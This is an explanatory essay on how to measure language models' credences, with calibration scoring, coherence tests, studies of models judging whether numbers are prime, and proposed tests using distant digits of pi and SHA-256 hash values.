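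Post-training can make the credence a model states differ from its token probability for "Yes" and from the share of its sampled answers that are "Yes". Suppose a model's credence that an odd number is prime is 7%, and developers reward it for every correct yes-or-no answer. It gets the most reward by answering "No" every time, so training pushes the probability of "Yes" towards zero. Those two measures then no longer show the 7%, though the model may still state that figure when asked.

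Bets test whether a model acts on its credence. The tester varies the payout until the model changes its choice, then calculates the probability that would make a rational bettor change at the same payout. This assumes that the model tries to maximise its average winnings and can do so. A model that avoids risk or ignores payouts will seem to have a credence it does not have.

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, the numbers one layer passes to the next. A tester trains it to predict whether a claim is true and uses its output as the credence. That output doesn't depend on how the model words its answer, but the probe may detect information the model never uses. A probe for primality could also do better than chance by detecting only the last digit. Keeling and Street point out that even a successful probe may not have found a belief, because a desire that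 happened to correlate with the truth would work as well.

### The 1,024-sided die

An undated blog post, *Heuristics when LLMs play a betting game*, compares bets with stated numbers. The prompt describes a fair 1,024-sided die and tells the model to maximise its expected winnings. Bet A pays 50 if the die lands on a prime, and bet B pays some other amount if it does not. The model must reply with only the letter of its choice. The author repeats the question with many different payouts for B.

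There are 172 primes up to 1,024, so the chance of a prime is 172/1,024, or 0.168. Bet A is therefore worth 8.40 on average, and bet B is worth 0.832 times its payout. The bets are worth the same when B pays 50 × 0.168/0.832, or about 10.1. A rational bettor switches from A to B when B's payout rises above that amount. A model that switches when B pays b is acting as if the chance of a prime were b/(50 + b).

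When asked for the probability directly, again without reasoning, all the models gave close estimates. GPT-4o's was near 1/ln 1,024, or 0.144, which corresponds to switching at a payout of 8.4. Their bets implied very different probabilities. Claude Sonnet 4 kept choosing B until its payout fell to about half a cent, if the amounts are dollars, which implies a probability of about 0.0001. With B paying one dollar, the model would have preferred B, worth 83 cents, to the other bet, worth $8.40. GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2 bet as if primes were more common than they are, and Mistral Large had the widest range of switching points.

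A model could make errors like these by following a simple rule, without estimating how common primes are. If it picks the bet more likely to win, it will always choose B, and if it picks the larger payout, it will switch at 50, as if the probability were one half. The prompt also always puts the primes under the letter A, so a preference for one letter could move the switching point.

A tester could check these explanations by swapping the letters and by adding a version of the prompt that states that 172 of the 1,024 sides win. If a model switches at the same wrong payout even when given the probability, the error is in how it bets.

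The blog post used a single prompt and models from 2024 and 2025. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, ran a much larger comparison that included newer models. They used 500 cases in each of three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Each model answered 16 prompts per case, some asking for a probability and others for a decision.

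Many of the decisions came in matched sets, which described the same choice in different ways. In one version, the model was told to act if the probability was above one third. In another, the penalty for missing a true case was twice the penalty for a false alarm. In a third, acting was a bet that won two points or lost one. All three imply the same threshold, so a model that has a credence and understands the instructions should make the same decision each time.

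Smolin and Wilder then used some of the answers to infer one hidden number between 0 and 1 for each case, and used that number to predict the remaining answers. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time. A single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Weaker models had different thresholds in the three versions, and often bet only at a higher probability. These differences largely disappeared in the strongest models.

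So the gap between what models said and how they bet in the die experiment may be mostly a weakness of older models. But Smolin and Wilder's questions were about patients, games and surveys, and a model may be better at giving a credence about a patient than about a sum it hasn't had time to work out. Anyone testing models on primes or digits should still compare the results of at least two elicitation methods.

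### Whether models have credences

The die results could mean that a model has no credence about primes and each prompt sets off a different habit, or that it has one and bets badly. Keeling and Street, who consider whether models have credences at all, argue that researchers who attribute confidence to models usually mean it literally, as a state inside the model that helps to explain what it does. They think it plausible that such states exist but find the evidence inconclusive, because statistical patterns in language might explain the same abilities. Even if models have credences, the usual methods may fail to measure them.

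Hofweber and colleagues argue that whether a model has beliefs depends on how it was trained. In their view, a belief is a state that is defective if it is false. The internal states of a base model, one that has had only pretraining, succeed if they help to predict text, whether or not the text is true. Such a model therefore has no beliefs, even if it represents the world in detail. Post-training that rewards truthful answers can change what counts as success for these states, and then they may be beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues admit that this account has a weakness, because human raters reward what they believe to be true, which is not always what is true.

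Smolin and Wilder ask whether treating a model as having beliefs helps to predict what it will do, leaving aside what belief is. By that standard, the most capable models count as having beliefs and the weakest barely do. Their results also show that, for traced answers, a credence belongs partly to a particular run. They had two models write several separate pieces of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each one. About half the variation in the answers came from which piece of reasoning the model had written.

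A tester can score stated probabilities without settling this debate. The debate matters when the tester wants to infer more from those probabilities, for example that a model that outputs 17% will also bet as if the chance were 17%.

### Calibration curves and the log score

To draw a calibration curve, the tester groups the answers by the probability the model gave and plots the share of true claims in each group. Perfect calibration produces a diagonal line. The expected calibration error is the average distance from that line, with each group weighted by its size.

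Suppose a model judges 1,000 random odd numbers near 10^12, of which 72 are prime. It gives 600 of them a 5% chance of being prime, and 12 of these (2%) are. It gives the other 400 a 30% chance, and 60 of these (15%) are. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.03 + 0.4 × 0.15, or 0.078. The model's probabilities are too high in both groups, but the numbers it rated more likely to be prime were prime much more often.

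The log score is the average penalty over a model's answers. If a model gives a probability p that a number is prime, the penalty is −ln p if the number is prime and −ln(1 − p) if it is not. A probability of 7.2% gives a penalty of 0.075 for each composite and 2.63 for each prime. The table gives the expected scores of some simple forecasters on random odd numbers near 10^12.

| Forecaster | Probability given | Log score |
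|---|---|---|
| Knows nothing | 50% every time | 0.693 |
| Too sure that numbers are composite | 1% every time | 0.343 |
| Knows the base rate | 7.2% every time | 0.260 |
| Checks for divisibility by 3 and 5 | 0% or 13.6% | 0.212 |
| Divides by all primes below 100 | 0% or 30% | 0.147 |

Only a score below 0.260 shows that a model is using information about individual numbers, and a model can reach 0.212 with just the two easiest divisibility checks. If half the numbers in the test set are prime, the threshold is instead 0.693, which is the score for always answering 50%.

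Accuracy alone would not show most of these differences. The second and third forecasters both call every number composite and are right 92.8% of the time, but the second scores much worse because it is too confident.

The model in the example scores 0.260, no better than the base rate. If it had given 2% and 15% instead of 5% and 30%, it would have scored 0.228. Its poor calibration therefore offset the gain from its ability to tell primes from composites. To test whether a model has this ability at all, a tester can use half the questions to work out a correction for its probabilities, then score the corrected probabilities on the other half.

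Under the log score, a model that assigns 0% to a number that turns out to be prime receives an infinite penalty. Testers usually avoid this by replacing 0 and 1 with limits such as 0.0001 and 0.9999, which they should fix in advance. With these limits, the largest penalty for one question is 9.21, as much as the base-rate forecaster's total penalty over 35 average questions. The score is also noisy because a hundred random odd numbers include only about seven primes. The base-rate forecaster's score on such a set has a standard error of about 0.066, which falls to 0.021 with a thousand numbers.

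### Calibration on general questions

The Brier score, a common alternative, averages the squared difference between each probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so its penalties are never infinite. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used it to score the stated confidence of 15 leading models. Several did worse than a baseline of calibrated random guessing despite reasonable accuracy, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

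In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measured a model's confidence by sampling 50 answers to each question at a temperature of 1, grouping answers with the same meaning, and taking the share of answers in the largest group. The questions came from two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions. In more than 650 evaluations, they tested models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, before and after post-training, and asked for a short answer, a full sentence or written reasoning.

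Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, and small ones did as well as large ones. Many post-trained models were overconfident. Models can lose calibration when developers train them on preferences between replies. The base version of Mistral 7B and a version trained further on example replies were fairly well calibrated, but a version then trained on such preferences was much worse.

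The paper explains this through the training penalty. Suppose a base model is right only 60% of the time when 70% of its samples agree. It could reduce its average penalty by moving some probability away from its most common answer in those cases, and pretraining should already have made such an easy improvement. But the network can make this adjustment only if it can estimate, before it starts writing, how likely it is to reach each answer. Training on rewards does not use the same penalty, so there is no reason to expect the model to stay calibrated afterward.

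Written reasoning violates the other condition, because the model cannot predict its answer before working it out. On the mathematics problems, base models that reasoned in writing were underconfident. On grade-school problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but it made up a much smaller share of their samples.

For primes and digits, this suggests that direct answers from a base model are the most likely to give sensible credences. But the argument covers only questions similar to the training text, and twelve-digit numbers may be too rare there. It is also hard to reconcile with Hofweber and colleagues' account, because the best-calibrated models are the ones they say have no beliefs.

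Michael and colleagues studied stated confidence in 11 models from 2024 and 2025, using six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence in their favoured answers and were right 79% of the time. One of the sets, LifeEval, resembles a test on primes because the tester can calculate the right probability. The prompt gives a person's sex and current age, and the model guesses their age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Michael and colleagues calculated the true probability from official US life tables.

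When a guess had to be within one year, the models gave it an average probability of 34.2% of being right, but only 9.6% of guesses were. When it had to be within 20 years, they gave an average of 80.5%, and 92.0% were right. The models were more confident when the task was easier, but their confidence changed less than their accuracy did. Psychologists have found the same hard-easy effect in people, and it arises whenever confidence tracks accuracy only imperfectly.

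Models that reason at length did much better than chat models on LifeEval. Their average calibration error was 0.037, compared with 0.150, and the correlation between their stated and true probabilities was 0.94, compared with 0.48. Claude Haiku 3, one of the older chat models, averaged 79.8% confidence when its true chance was 53.0%. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 53.4%, with a true chance of 53.8%.

Written reasoning helped here but hurt in Nakkiran and colleagues' study, which measured something different. A model that has reasoned can state a good probability at the end of a single run even if its final answers vary between runs. Token probabilities are a poor guide to a model's confidence after it has reasoned. Michael and colleagues point out that once a model has written that the answer is C, the token C is almost certain to follow, however doubtful the reasoning was.

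Models are also overconfident on hard questions outside LifeEval. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reports the gap between stated confidence and accuracy for 12 models. On standard tasks, the gap ranged from slight underconfidence to 41 percentage points of overconfidence. On hard tasks, every model was overconfident, by between 20 and 63 points. Judging a large number without calculation is a hard task, so a tester should expect stated probabilities that are too extreme.

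### Coherence tests

A tester can also find faults without knowing any answers, by checking whether a model's credences are consistent. Its credences that a number is prime and that it is composite should add up to 1. If it gives 20% and 90%, a bookmaker can sell it a pair of bets known as a Dutch book, on which it is certain to lose. The model pays 20 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the number is prime, and 90 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it is composite. Exactly one ticket will pay, so the bookmaker collects $1.10, pays out $1 and keeps 10 cents.

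*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) searches for three kinds of Dutch book. The first uses two descriptions of the same event, which should have the same probability. The second uses an event that includes another and so should be at least as probable. The third uses a complete set of alternatives, whose probabilities should add up to 1. A bookmaker could increase the profit from any of these without limit by raising the stakes, so the paper records only whether a Dutch book exists.

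Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measure the size of the fault by limiting the total stake to one unit and calculating the largest profit a bookmaker could guarantee. In the example above, this is 5 cents per dollar staked. They asked 15 models for the probability that a share's return on the next day would fall within various ranges. One model gave 40.00% to one range and 38.33% to the range next to it, but 81.67% to the two combined. Buying bets on the two separate ranges and selling a bet on the combined range guarantees a profit of about 1.1% of the total stake.

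The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Random variation explained little of GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence, since 95% of its answers were identical in all five runs. Irrelevant remarks, such as that the user's phone battery was at 70%, increased the average guaranteed profit for GPT-OSS-120B, in some cases about tenfold. Asking about all 14 ranges in one prompt almost removed the incoherence, probably because the model could then make its answers consistent. A coherence test should therefore put each question in a separate conversation.

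A model that is coherent within one question format can still give inconsistent credences when a claim is paraphrased. Dragonevskiy tested four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and found that typical incoherence within a format was close to zero for the 3-billion and 7-billion Qwen models. But when the same claim appeared as a yes-or-no question in Russian and a true-or-false question in English, a bookmaker could make an average profit of 0.064 per unit staked against the 7-billion model. Its answers were stable for capital cities but unstable for the heights of mountains and lengths of rivers, which suggests that wording matters most where the model is unsure.

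The same paper shows why pretraining could produce this. Suppose one author asserts a claim and another denies it, each writes half the texts about it, and the style of a question identifies the author with 75% probability. The best predictor of the text will give the claim 75% in one style and 25% in the other. Both figures are correct probabilities that the author asserts the claim, but whether the claim is true does not depend on the style of the question.

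Coherent answers can still be badly calibrated. If a model gives every odd number near 10^12 a 50% chance of being prime and a 50% chance of being composite, nobody can make a Dutch book against it on that pair of claims, but its log loss is 0.693. Something similar happened when Dragonevskiy trained a model to give probabilities that a bookmaker could not profit from. Half the runs went wrong, and in some of them the model gave 50% to everything. Adding a penalty for wrong answers on claims whose truth was known made most runs stable.

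In Andrews and Sarkar's study, the more coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But incoherence varied about a hundredfold between models, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Certainty can also make a model look coherent, because a model that gives 100% to a claim and 0% to its negation passes the test even when the claim is false. Dragonevskiy found that the 7-billion-parameter model was nearly certain of most of its answers.

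## Testing models on prime numbers

The best-known tests of language models on prime numbers date from 2023. The models are long obsolete, but the mistakes in the tests are easy to repeat. For *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), Zhang, Press and colleagues asked GPT-4 and ChatGPT whether each of 500 random primes between 1,000 and 20,000 was prime, so the right answer was always "Yes". They wanted to study how a model justifies a wrong answer, and a model that answers "No" usually gives a factorization, which a tester can check. GPT-4, for example, answered that 9,677 was not prime because it was 13 × 745, but 13 × 745 is 9,685. In a new conversation, it correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9,677.

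Across this test and two others, about flight connections and US senators, GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own false claims when shown them separately, and ChatGPT rejected 67%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the false claims to the order of the reply. Both models nearly always began with "Yes" or "No", before any written calculation, and then wrote an explanation to fit that answer. Asking for the steps first cut the errors on primes to 10% or less. But because the test contained only primes, this result doesn't show whether the steps helped the models look for divisors or just made them answer "Yes" more often.

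### GPT-4's fall from 97.6% to 2.4%

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) reused the 500 primes to compare the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The paper's first version reported that GPT-4's accuracy had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%, and many readers concluded that the model was getting worse.

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that every number in the test was prime. They tested the models on 500 composites from the same range, each the product of two primes above 30. The March version of GPT-4 called almost every number prime, and the June version called almost every number composite. GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. Each version mostly gave the same answer whatever the number, and that answer switched between March and June.

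Chen and colleagues then added 500 composites to their test, drawn evenly from those between 1,000 and 20,000. A model that always gives the same answer scores 50% on the revised test.

| Model version | Direct answers | Asked to write steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 59.6% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 51.0% | 51.1% |
| GPT-3.5, March 2023 | 50.5% | 49.6% |
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 60.4% | 76.2% |

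When the prompt asked for steps, GPT-4's accuracy now fell from 84% in March to 51% in June. The June version left out the steps. Its replies averaged 3.9 characters, compared with 638.3 in March, and it called 98.7% of the numbers composite. In March, GPT-3.5 tended to write "No" before its reasoning, so it was marked wrong even when the reasoning ended with the right answer. The "traced" column therefore mixes answers written after the steps with answers written before them or without any steps.

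### What a last-digit check would score

The choice of composites can explain why the 84% seems to conflict with Narayanan and Kapoor's finding that the March version called nearly everything prime. Of the 16,907 composites between 1,000 and 20,000, 67% end in an even digit or a 5. A model that called those numbers composite and all others prime would get every prime and about two-thirds of the composites right, and score about 84% on the revised test. It would call all of Narayanan and Kapoor's composites prime, because they have no small factors.

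This doesn't prove that GPT-4 followed such a rule, but its score is no evidence that it did more. The examples that Chen and colleagues print also fit the rule. GPT-4 correctly rejected 16450 and 9175, whose last digits show that they aren't prime. It also wrote that 4323 leaves a remainder when divided by 3, although 4323 is 3 × 1441.

The two teams interpreted the same written steps differently. For the prime 19997, GPT-4 listed the 33 odd primes up to 139, stated that none divides the number, and concluded that it was prime. Chen and colleagues checked eight replies by hand and judged the logic mostly sound. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the model had listed the divisors without dividing by any of them. They would accept a remainder for each prime as clear evidence of a calculation, but they consider it a grey area when the list only has "not a factor" after each prime.

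A yes-or-no answer also doesn't show how far the model's credence has moved. Chen and colleagues used a temperature of 0.1, which raises the odds of an answer to the tenth power. For one-word answers, this turns a 59% probability of "Yes" into about 97.6%, and 41% into about 2.4%. The actual change was more complicated because the March version wrote out steps, but a modest shift across 50% can look like a collapse. On a set of half primes and half composites with no small factors, 41% and 59% are both close to the right credence of 50%.

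Small numbers also make it hard to distinguish a preference for primes from an avoidance of multiples of 3. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a study of the numbers that models favour when they choose one, could not separate the two. Of the 16 odd composites up to 100 that are not multiples of 5, 13 are multiples of 3. Near 10^12, only about 37% of such composites are multiples of 3, so a tester can find plenty of others to distinguish the two habits.

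### A false factorization that follows the digits

A model can also misjudge a prime because the prime's digits resemble those of another number. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (Sun, Gai and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from its tests of two open models, Olmo-7B and Llama-70B. Asked whether 10463 is prime, a model replied that it is not, because it equals 103 × 101. But 10463 is prime, and 103 × 101 is 10403, which differs from it in one digit.

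To find the cause, Sun and colleagues made hundreds of variants of each question by replacing random tokens with similar ones. They searched these for the set of tokens that most increased the probability of the false output. For 10463, the set was "104", "63" and "prime". They then put the tokens into new text, filling the gaps with random tokens or with words supplied by other language models. One resulting sentence described 10463 as "the prime defendant" in a trial of numerical anomalies, and the model again replied with 103 × 101.

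Such a sentence is more related to factorization than it looks, because a standing instruction still told the model to answer yes or no and to factorize the number if the answer was no. But the instruction does not explain why the same false factors returned. When the digits appeared at the end of a different number, 12310463, the model replied 103 × 119527, which is also wrong and again includes 103.

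On the questions about primes, the false factors recurred in 70.4% of the new texts for Llama-70B and 29.4% for Olmo-7B when half of the original tokens remained. These rates don't show how common such errors are, because Sun and colleagues selected the 100 questions on which each false output occurred most often. They also counted any reply that repeated one of the false factors.

Olmo's training text is public, so the researchers could check where the associations came from. Across all question types, the rate at which a set of tokens triggered a false output had a correlation of 0.72 with how often documents containing those tokens also contained that output. The digits of 10463 are therefore a surface cue, a feature of the question that changes the model's answer without bearing on the truth. A model that reacts to them may confidently give a specific factorization without having done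 any division.

### A network trained on primes

The 2023 tests used models trained on general text. Lee and Kim (2024), in *Exploring Prime Number Classification*, instead trained a network only to recognise primes. They trained it on the integers up to a million and tested it on the next two million. It correctly classified over 99% of the primes and 79% of the non-primes.

The first figure is the network's recall, the share of actual primes that it called prime. Its precision, the share of the numbers it called prime that were prime, was much lower. The two recall figures imply a precision of about 0.26, because only 6.9% of the numbers in the test range are prime and the network wrongly accepted 21% of the non-primes.

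A test that checks only for divisibility by 2, 3 and 5, and calls every other number prime, would get almost identical results. It would accept every prime, reject 78.8% of the non-primes and have a precision of 0.26. Adding a check for 7 would raise the share of non-primes rejected to 83%. The network's scores are therefore no evidence that it had learned to use divisibility by any prime above 5.

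Lee and Kim's encoding of the numbers helps to explain this. They represented each number as a single 1 in a 150 × 150 × 150 grid of zeros. The 1's position along one side of the grid is the number's residue modulo 150, and because 150 is 2 × 3 × 5 × 5, that position alone shows whether 2, 3 or 5 divides the number. The network only had to learn that primes occur at 40 of the 150 positions. This would also explain why it reached its final accuracy before it had seen all the training numbers once. Lee and Kim observed that many of the composites it wrongly classified as prime were products of two primes, but a check for 2, 3 and 5 would also let through many such numbers.

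A precision of 0.26, though low, equals the target credence for someone who has made those three checks. Near two million, the density of primes is about 1/14.5, and passing the three checks multiplies that by 3.75, which gives 26%. A network that gave 26% to every such number would be well calibrated. Lee and Kim's network called them all prime because its training penalty weighted errors on primes several times as heavily as other errors. With a weight of 7, the output that minimises the penalty rises from 26% to 71%, above the threshold for answering "prime". At a weight of 3, where the best output is only just above 50%, the network called no number prime. The results hardly changed for weights between 7 and 25.

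Accuracy can be misleading here even without such a weight. Lee and Kim mention an earlier classifier that was right 84% of the time on numbers up to 9,999, but answering "composite" every time over that whole range is right 87.7% of the time.

### A network written to find factors

Despite these failures, a transformer, the kind of network that language models use, can be built to recognise primes in one pass. Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, had Claude Opus 5.5 write the weights of small transformers directly, without any training. One of these finds the smallest prime factor of any number from 2 to 99,999. For 3127 it outputs 53, and for a prime it outputs the number itself.

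The network has only two blocks of layers. The first multiplies each digit by its place value and adds the results to get the number n. It then divides n by all 65 primes up to 316 at once, using one neuron for each prime. Each neuron passes its quotient through a cosine function that produces a signal only if the quotient is a whole number. If several neurons produce a signal, the network suppresses all but the one for the smallest prime. The second block outputs that prime, or copies n if there was no signal. Every composite below 100,000 has a prime factor no larger than 316, so the method misses none. The network got all 2,000 hidden test numbers right.

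Zhang and colleagues argued, based on unproved assumptions about parallel computation, that a transformer cannot test for primality in a single step, though they noted that this limit applies only to numbers above some size. The network by Mehta and colleagues shows that the numbers in the 2023 tests, all below 20,000, were small enough to test in a single step, so GPT-4's architecture did not require it to guess.

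Training is unlikely to produce such a network by chance, because each further prime matters for fewer numbers. Checking divisibility by 2 rules out about half of all numbers, but the neuron for 313 is needed for only two composites below 100,000, 97,969 (313 × 313) and 99,221 (313 × 317). General text would contain very few questions that a model could answer better by knowing that either number is composite.

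The method also becomes harder to use as the numbers grow. For twelve-digit numbers, it would need 78,498 neurons, which is possible for a large model. But the network would have to distinguish a whole number from one that is off by about a millionth, when the quotient may be in the hundreds of billions. Mehta and colleagues' network stores its values with 64 bits, while language models commonly use 16 or fewer. A tester who wants numbers that a model can't classify in a direct answer should therefore use twelve digits rather than five.

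### Whether models register that a question is too hard

A model that cannot tell whether a number is prime might still detect that it cannot. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this in six open models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, using 15 kinds of task that included arithmetic, historical dates and tracing code. In one kind, the model had to say whether a number was prime, with numbers ranging from 17 to 104729.

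They first made each model answer without tools and labelled the tasks it got wrong as needing a tool. They then trained a probe to predict this label from the model's activations at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. On new tasks, the probe's AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.96. AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a random task that needs a tool than to a random task that doesn't, so guessing would score 0.5.

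The models did not act on this information. Llama-3.3-70B called tools 1,482 times on 750 easy tasks. Sun and colleagues used the probe to select a sentence about whether the model needed a tool, and had the software begin each reply with that sentence. On average, this cut tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 percentage points.

The result is only indirect evidence about primes, because the AUROC combines all 15 kinds of task. A probe could do well partly by detecting which kinds are harder. However, the probe still scored between 0.83 and 0.96 within each level of difficulty, and probes trained on three of the five kinds in a category worked about as well on all five. This suggests the probes detect something more general.

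Answers to yes-or-no questions also make poor labels for whether a model needs a tool. A model that always answers "composite" gets every composite right, so the method would record that it needs no tool for those numbers. Many web pages mention that 104,729 is the ten-thousandth prime, so a model may have memorized the answer.

Even a perfect probe of this kind would not measure a model's credence that a number is prime. A model that calls every randomly chosen odd number near 10^12 composite is right 92.8% of the time without testing any of them. It has little need for a tool if only average accuracy matters.

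### A test of stated probabilities

None of these studies compares the probability a model states for an individual number with the target credence. The question in the experiment with the 1,024-sided die was only about the share of primes in a whole range. The following design would make the comparison.

The tester draws 1,000 random odd numbers near 10^12 and asks the model how likely each one is to be prime, in a new conversation each time, with tools and written steps turned off. In the prompt, the tester explains how the number was drawn and asks for a percentage to one decimal place, to discourage rounding to the nearest 5%. As a second measure, the tester asks whether the number is prime, requests a yes or a no, and records the token probability of "Yes".

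Next, the tester groups the answers by each number's smallest prime factor. The sample should contain about 333 multiples of 3, 133 other multiples of 5, 76 further multiples of 7, 217 numbers whose smallest factor is between 11 and 97, and 241 with no factor below 100, of which 72 are prime. A model that checks only for 3 and 5 should put the probability of being prime at nearly 0% in the first two groups and about 13.6% in all the others. If a model gives multiples of 7 a clearly lower probability than primes, it must also be detecting something about 7.

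A second set of 500 primes and 500 composites tests whether the model can do more than find small factors. The tester pairs each prime with the nearest composite that has the same last digit and no factor below 100. Paired numbers usually differ only in their last two or three digits, so they offer few surface cues. The prompt must state that half the numbers are prime and that none has a factor below 100. The table extends the earlier table of log scores with the matched pairs and one more forecaster.

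| Forecaster | Random odd numbers | Matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gives 1% every time | 0.343 | 2.31 |
| Gives the base rate | 0.260 | 0.693 |
| Also checks for 3 and 5 | 0.212 | 0.693 |
| Also divides by all primes below 100 | 0.147 | 0.693 |
| Also divides by all primes below 1,000 | 0.111 | 0.49 |

The tester should subtract a forecaster's penalty from the model's on each question and average the differences. This is much more precise than comparing two separate averages, because both penalties depend on the same few primes. For example, the expected difference in penalty between the base-rate forecaster and the one that checks divisibility by 3 and 5 is 0.048. With 1,000 numbers, the standard error of that difference is about 0.006, compared with 0.021 for the base-rate forecaster's average penalty alone.

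To plot stated probability against target credence, the tester needs questions with different targets. One way is to describe a number without showing it, for example as a random odd number near 10^12 that is not divisible by 3 or 5. Different descriptions can give targets of 3.6%, 7.2%, 9.0%, 13.6% and 30%. If a model gives sensible figures for these descriptions but not for actual numbers that fit them, it has probably learned how common primes are but is reacting to the digits. If it gets both wrong, it may not have learned the density or may be unable to adjust it for the information given.

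When models write out their calculations, the test needs longer numbers, because a model that writes long enough can carry out the Miller-Rabin test on a twelve-digit number. The tester can work out a separate target probability for each reply from the calculations in it, counting a division only if the model wrote the correct remainder. For example, if a model divides a 30-digit number by every prime below 100 and finds no factor, the target is 8.31/69.1, or 12%, so stating 95% is overconfident. Only listing those primes, as GPT-4 did for 19997, does not change the target.

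## Testing models on distant digits and hash values

A few divisions can change the credence that a large number is prime, but no known check short of the full calculation favours one value over another for a distant decimal digit of pi, such as the trillionth. The target credence is therefore 10% for each digit. A flat target like this applies when the value is fixed, the reasoner cannot work it out with the computation available, and nobody knows a quick rule that makes some values likelier than others. The tester then knows the target distribution and can measure how far a model departs from it without looking up the digit.

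### Whether the digits of pi are evenly spread

Mathematicians believe that pi is normal, but *Can π generate itself?* (2026) called this an open question in August 2026. *On the normality of the concatenated Fibonacci constant* (2026) notes that there is no proof for any base, and Google DeepMind's *Normality of mathematical constants*, part of a library of formally stated conjectures, also lists the problem as open. The Riemann hypothesis was settled three months after the August paper, so a tester should check whether the normality of pi is still an open question before relying on these sources.

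Pi is irrational, so its digits never settle into a repeating cycle. Mathematicians have proved little else about the sequence, according to *Digits of pi* (2025). Scientific American's *Do the Digits of Pi Actually Contain All of Shakespeare?* points out that, for all anyone knows, there could be no more fives after the quadrillionth digit.

The computed digits of pi are very evenly distributed. In 2016 Peter Trueb counted about 22.5 trillion of them, and each digit's frequency was within 1.9 standard deviations of one tenth, or about 0.000012 percentage points. If a tester draws positions at random from those digits, the base rate for each digit is 10%, even if later digits are distributed differently.

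A number can be normal without 10% being the right probability for a particular digit. Champernowne's number, 0.123456789101112…, lists the whole numbers in order. *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy* (2026) uses it as an example of a number that is normal but not random. The numbers with one to five digits fill its first 488,889 decimal places, and the next 511,111 places end at the first digit of 185,185. Its millionth digit is therefore 1, and anyone who can do this calculation should be certain of it.

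Digits of a single number can also have different targets. The millionth Fibonacci number has 208,988 digits. Its last digit is 5, because the last digits of Fibonacci numbers repeat every 60 terms and the 40th term ends in 5. A calculation with logarithms shows that its first digit is 1, and someone without time for that could use Benford's law to give 1 a probability of 30%. No shortcut of either kind is known for a digit in the middle. The paper on the Fibonacci constant shows that the patterns at the two ends affect a negligible share of the digits in large Fibonacci numbers, so the middle digits are the obstacle to proving that the constant is normal.

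### Memorised digits and digits with a formula

The opening digits of pi test memory. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) reports that GPT-2, a model from 2019, recited more than 800 of them. Reciting digits in order is easier than naming one by its position, because a model that answers directly cannot first count through 500 digits. Some positions are well known, though. Many web pages mention that six nines in a row begin at the 762nd decimal place. For digits between the famous ones and the distant ones, the target depends on what a model has memorised, so a tester who wants a flat target should avoid that range.

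Hexadecimal digits, which count in sixteens and run from 0 to F, need more care. In 1995 Simon Plouffe found a formula, published with David Bailey and Peter Borwein, that gives one such digit without the earlier ones:

π = Σ 16^(−k) · [4/(8k+1) − 2/(8k+4) − 1/(8k+5) − 1/(8k+6)], summed over k = 0, 1, 2, …

To find the nth digit after the point, one multiplies the sum by 16^(n−1) and keeps only the fractional part. For the second digit, the fractional part is 0.2655. Multiplying it by 16 gives 4.25, so the digit is 4, which matches pi's hexadecimal expansion, 3.243F.... For large n, the repeated squaring used in the Miller-Rabin test gives each power of 16 modulo its denominator, so the numbers never become large.

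The method saves memory, but the work still grows with n. The 10,000th digit takes about 40,000 residues, each needing up to 13 squarings, or roughly half a million small steps. A model can't do that many steps in a direct answer, so it should give each of the 16 possible digits a probability of 1/16, or 6.25%. If the model can write out its working, the tester has to check whether the permitted reply is long enough to compute the digit at that position. Early hexadecimal digits are also unsuitable because the model may have memorized them. The Blowfish cipher uses the first 8,336 as constants, and its source code is widely available online. Positions beyond a billion avoid both problems.

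The formula may also help to settle whether pi is normal. Bailey and Richard Crandall showed that constants with such formulas are normal if certain sequences derived from the formulas are spread evenly between 0 and 1, but nobody has proved that they are spread this way.

### Hash values

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string. SHA-256, one of the most common, produces 64 hexadecimal characters, and changing one letter of the text changes nearly all of them. A computer can quickly calculate the hash from the text, but there is no known way to predict even one character better than chance without calculating it. For a random text, a model that has not calculated the hash should therefore give each of the 16 possible values of a character a probability of 6.25%.

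The exceptions are hashes that a model has seen in training alongside the original text. The hash of "password" begins 5e884898, and the hash of an empty text begins e3b0c442. Both appear on many web pages, so a model may rightly be sure of them.

Writing out the steps helps less with hashes than with primes. SHA-256 puts a short text through 64 rounds, which together need roughly 2,300 operations on 32-bit numbers, and one error scrambles the result. A model that got each operation right 99.9% of the time would finish without an error in about one attempt in ten. It should then be about 16% confident in the first hexadecimal character of its answer, which is 10% for a correct calculation plus a sixteenth of the remaining 90% for a wrong one that matches by chance.

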